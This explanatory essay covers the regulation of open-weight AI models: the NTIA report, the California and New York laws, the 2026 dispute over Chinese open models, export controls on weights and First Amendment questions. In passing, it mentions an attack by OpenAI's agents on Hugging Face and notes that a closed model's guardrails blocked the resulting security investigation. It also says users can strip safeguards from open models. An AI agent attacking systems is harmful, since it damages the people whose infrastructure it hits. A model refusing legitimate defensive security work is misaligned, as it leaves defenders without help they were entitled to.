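In Executive Order 14110, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks rather than restrict the weights of models then available.

It considered marginal risk and found too little evidence to conclude that this risk justified restrictions, or that it never would. It also found clear benefits, since more companies and researchers could take part in developing AI and users could run a model without sending their data to anyone. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of limiting access if a future model crossed them.

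Monitoring can't undo a release, so it is more useful for preparing for the next one. Because open-weight models have followed closed ones by some months, a government could test the closed ones and decide what to do before an open equivalent appears. That requires an agency with access to closed models and the authority to act in time. NTIA's advice provided for neither, and Trump revoked the executive order that led to it six months later. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA and encouraged open-weight models as a source of American influence.

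SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down. Opponents said this would end open releases, because developers can't switch off other people's copies. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, clarified that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

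The law California passed a year later, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no shutdown duty and no special rules for open-weight developers. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. A developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights, which implies that some developers will release theirs. New York's RAISE Act has no open-weight exemption either.

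The California law contains a version of marginal risk. A model's output does not count towards a catastrophic risk if the same information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the existing source, but not a rival's open model. This keeps each release from looking harmless merely by comparison with the one before it.

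The same reporting rules still affect open and closed models differently. A company that runs its own model can see many of the incidents it has to report. A company that publishes its model's weights often learns of misuse only if a victim or a journalist traces it back to the model, so it may have less to report even if its model does more harm.

### The fight over Chinese models in 2026

Chinese companies strengthened the objection. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning companies that started behind trust and users around the world, at the expense of revenue.

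PPC Land summarises reports that Trump administration officials had already discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials wanted to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Colleagues who worried about innovation blocked these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft.

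On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories within days, and AI Central's *Cui Bono* puts the total at more than 270 after two weeks. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

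The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked for more public computing resources and for rules against unlawful distillation that are narrow enough to keep ordinary uses of the technique legal.

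Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, or a hostile government, whose most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret and never published. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

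He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

The critics focused on distillation and Anthropic's motives. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that calling distillation theft is nonsense, because a developer who distils a model learns from its answers much as AI companies learned from other people's books. He also doubts that Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. AI Central observes that Anthropic's proposals match its commercial interests, since chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment. But The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke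 with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the letter's backers had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models.

Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents that month supports the letter in one field, cybersecurity. After a closed model's guardrails blocked its investigation, the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. A ban on Chinese models would have taken away the tool that worked. The case is weak evidence about biology, because people can't be protected as quickly as servers can be patched.

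Amodei wants testing to settle whether openness adds risk, but his proposal also leaves open the hard question of how much tampering with safeguards the tests should simulate. Suppose an open and a closed model could both explain how to make a dangerous pathogen if no safeguards stopped them. The closed model might pass a test because filters block the answer, while the open one would fail if testers assumed, correctly, that users can strip its safeguards. A rule that applied the same test to everyone would then stop the open release and allow the closed one. That could be the right result, but for the most capable models it would in effect restrict publishing weights, even if the rule was not described as a ban.

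Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese models nor blacklisted their developers for distillation. Congress was considering narrower bills on what the government itself may use. A House bill would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would also cover derivatives, including models made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling a Chinese one. Such a rule can keep a Chinese model out of a military network if suppliers know and disclose where their models came from, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

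### Export controls on weights

An export control on weights could require a licence to send a closed model's weights to a data centre abroad, or a licence to publish weights at all. The United States tried only the first kind. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS wanted companies to store such weights abroad only under strict security.

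The rule left out open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding explains. American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can obtain freely, so including open weights would have broken with a long-standing principle. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, the rule would therefore have stopped applying to closed models that they overtook, which avoided restricting capabilities that foreigners could already download.

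BIS never enforced the requirement. The rule limiting chip rentals, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight. The United States now has no general export control written for model weights, but the Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a named company, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed.

China has moved in the opposite direction. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the core technology of large models, including weights. According to ChinaTalk, the requirement would apply to any model that used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, has at least two trillion weights, or is in the global top ten on a recognised ranking. As of 20 October, the highest estimates of training compute for released Chinese models were about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but four models since mid-2024,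 including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. The size condition is well suited to the models of Chinese developers, who are short of chips and often build very large models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time. But developers could avoid meeting that condition by building models with slightly fewer than two trillion weights.

The table shows how the laws would apply to a hypothetical Chinese model with 2.4 trillion weights, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that its developer plans to publish.

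| Law | Is the model covered? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | The developer loses the open-source exemption and must evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
| California and New York | No, below 10^26 FLOP | No frontier-model duties |
| US export rules | No general control on weights | No licence |
| China's draft list | Yes, above two trillion weights | A licence before export, which may be automatic |

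The last entry could make a great difference. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has described automatic licences for open-source releases, but warns companies not to rely on them until the final rules appear. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before it takes effect. Access through apps and paid services would also remain unrestricted, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of both the list and the registration duty as unsettled.

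The case for controlling weights is strongest before publication, while the company still knows where its copies are. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to publish would apply control at one such point.

The main argument against an American licence is that people could still download Chinese models, so the licence would drive users away from American developers without making anyone safer. The Chinese draft weakens that argument slightly, because a licensing system would let Beijing end the supply of Chinese open weights at short notice. If both governments controlled the release of their countries' most capable models, even for different reasons, a dangerous capability might stay private for longer. But Beijing appears to be motivated by protecting intellectual property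 and state security, and a licensing office with those aims could approve a model that endangers people elsewhere.

### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

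The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing source code, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

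These cases are hard to apply to weights, because people write and read source code, whereas an algorithm produces weights and nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. But researchers do publish weights so that others can examine and repeat their work, much as they publish data. If courts treated weights like the DVD program, they might well uphold a rule aimed at a dangerous function, such as helping to make a pathogen, but would almost certainly strike down one aimed at a model's political opinions.

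Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whichever way the courts decide. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the law allows the ban. Under similar rules for AI, the government would have to prove by a deadline that a model is dangerous, so an agency could not block its release merely by failing to answer.

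A ban on downloading Chinese models could also conflict with Americans' right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. If weights are speech, a general ban on downloading them would face the same objection. The bills on federal purchasing mostly avoid this problem, since a government has wide freedom to choose the software it uses.
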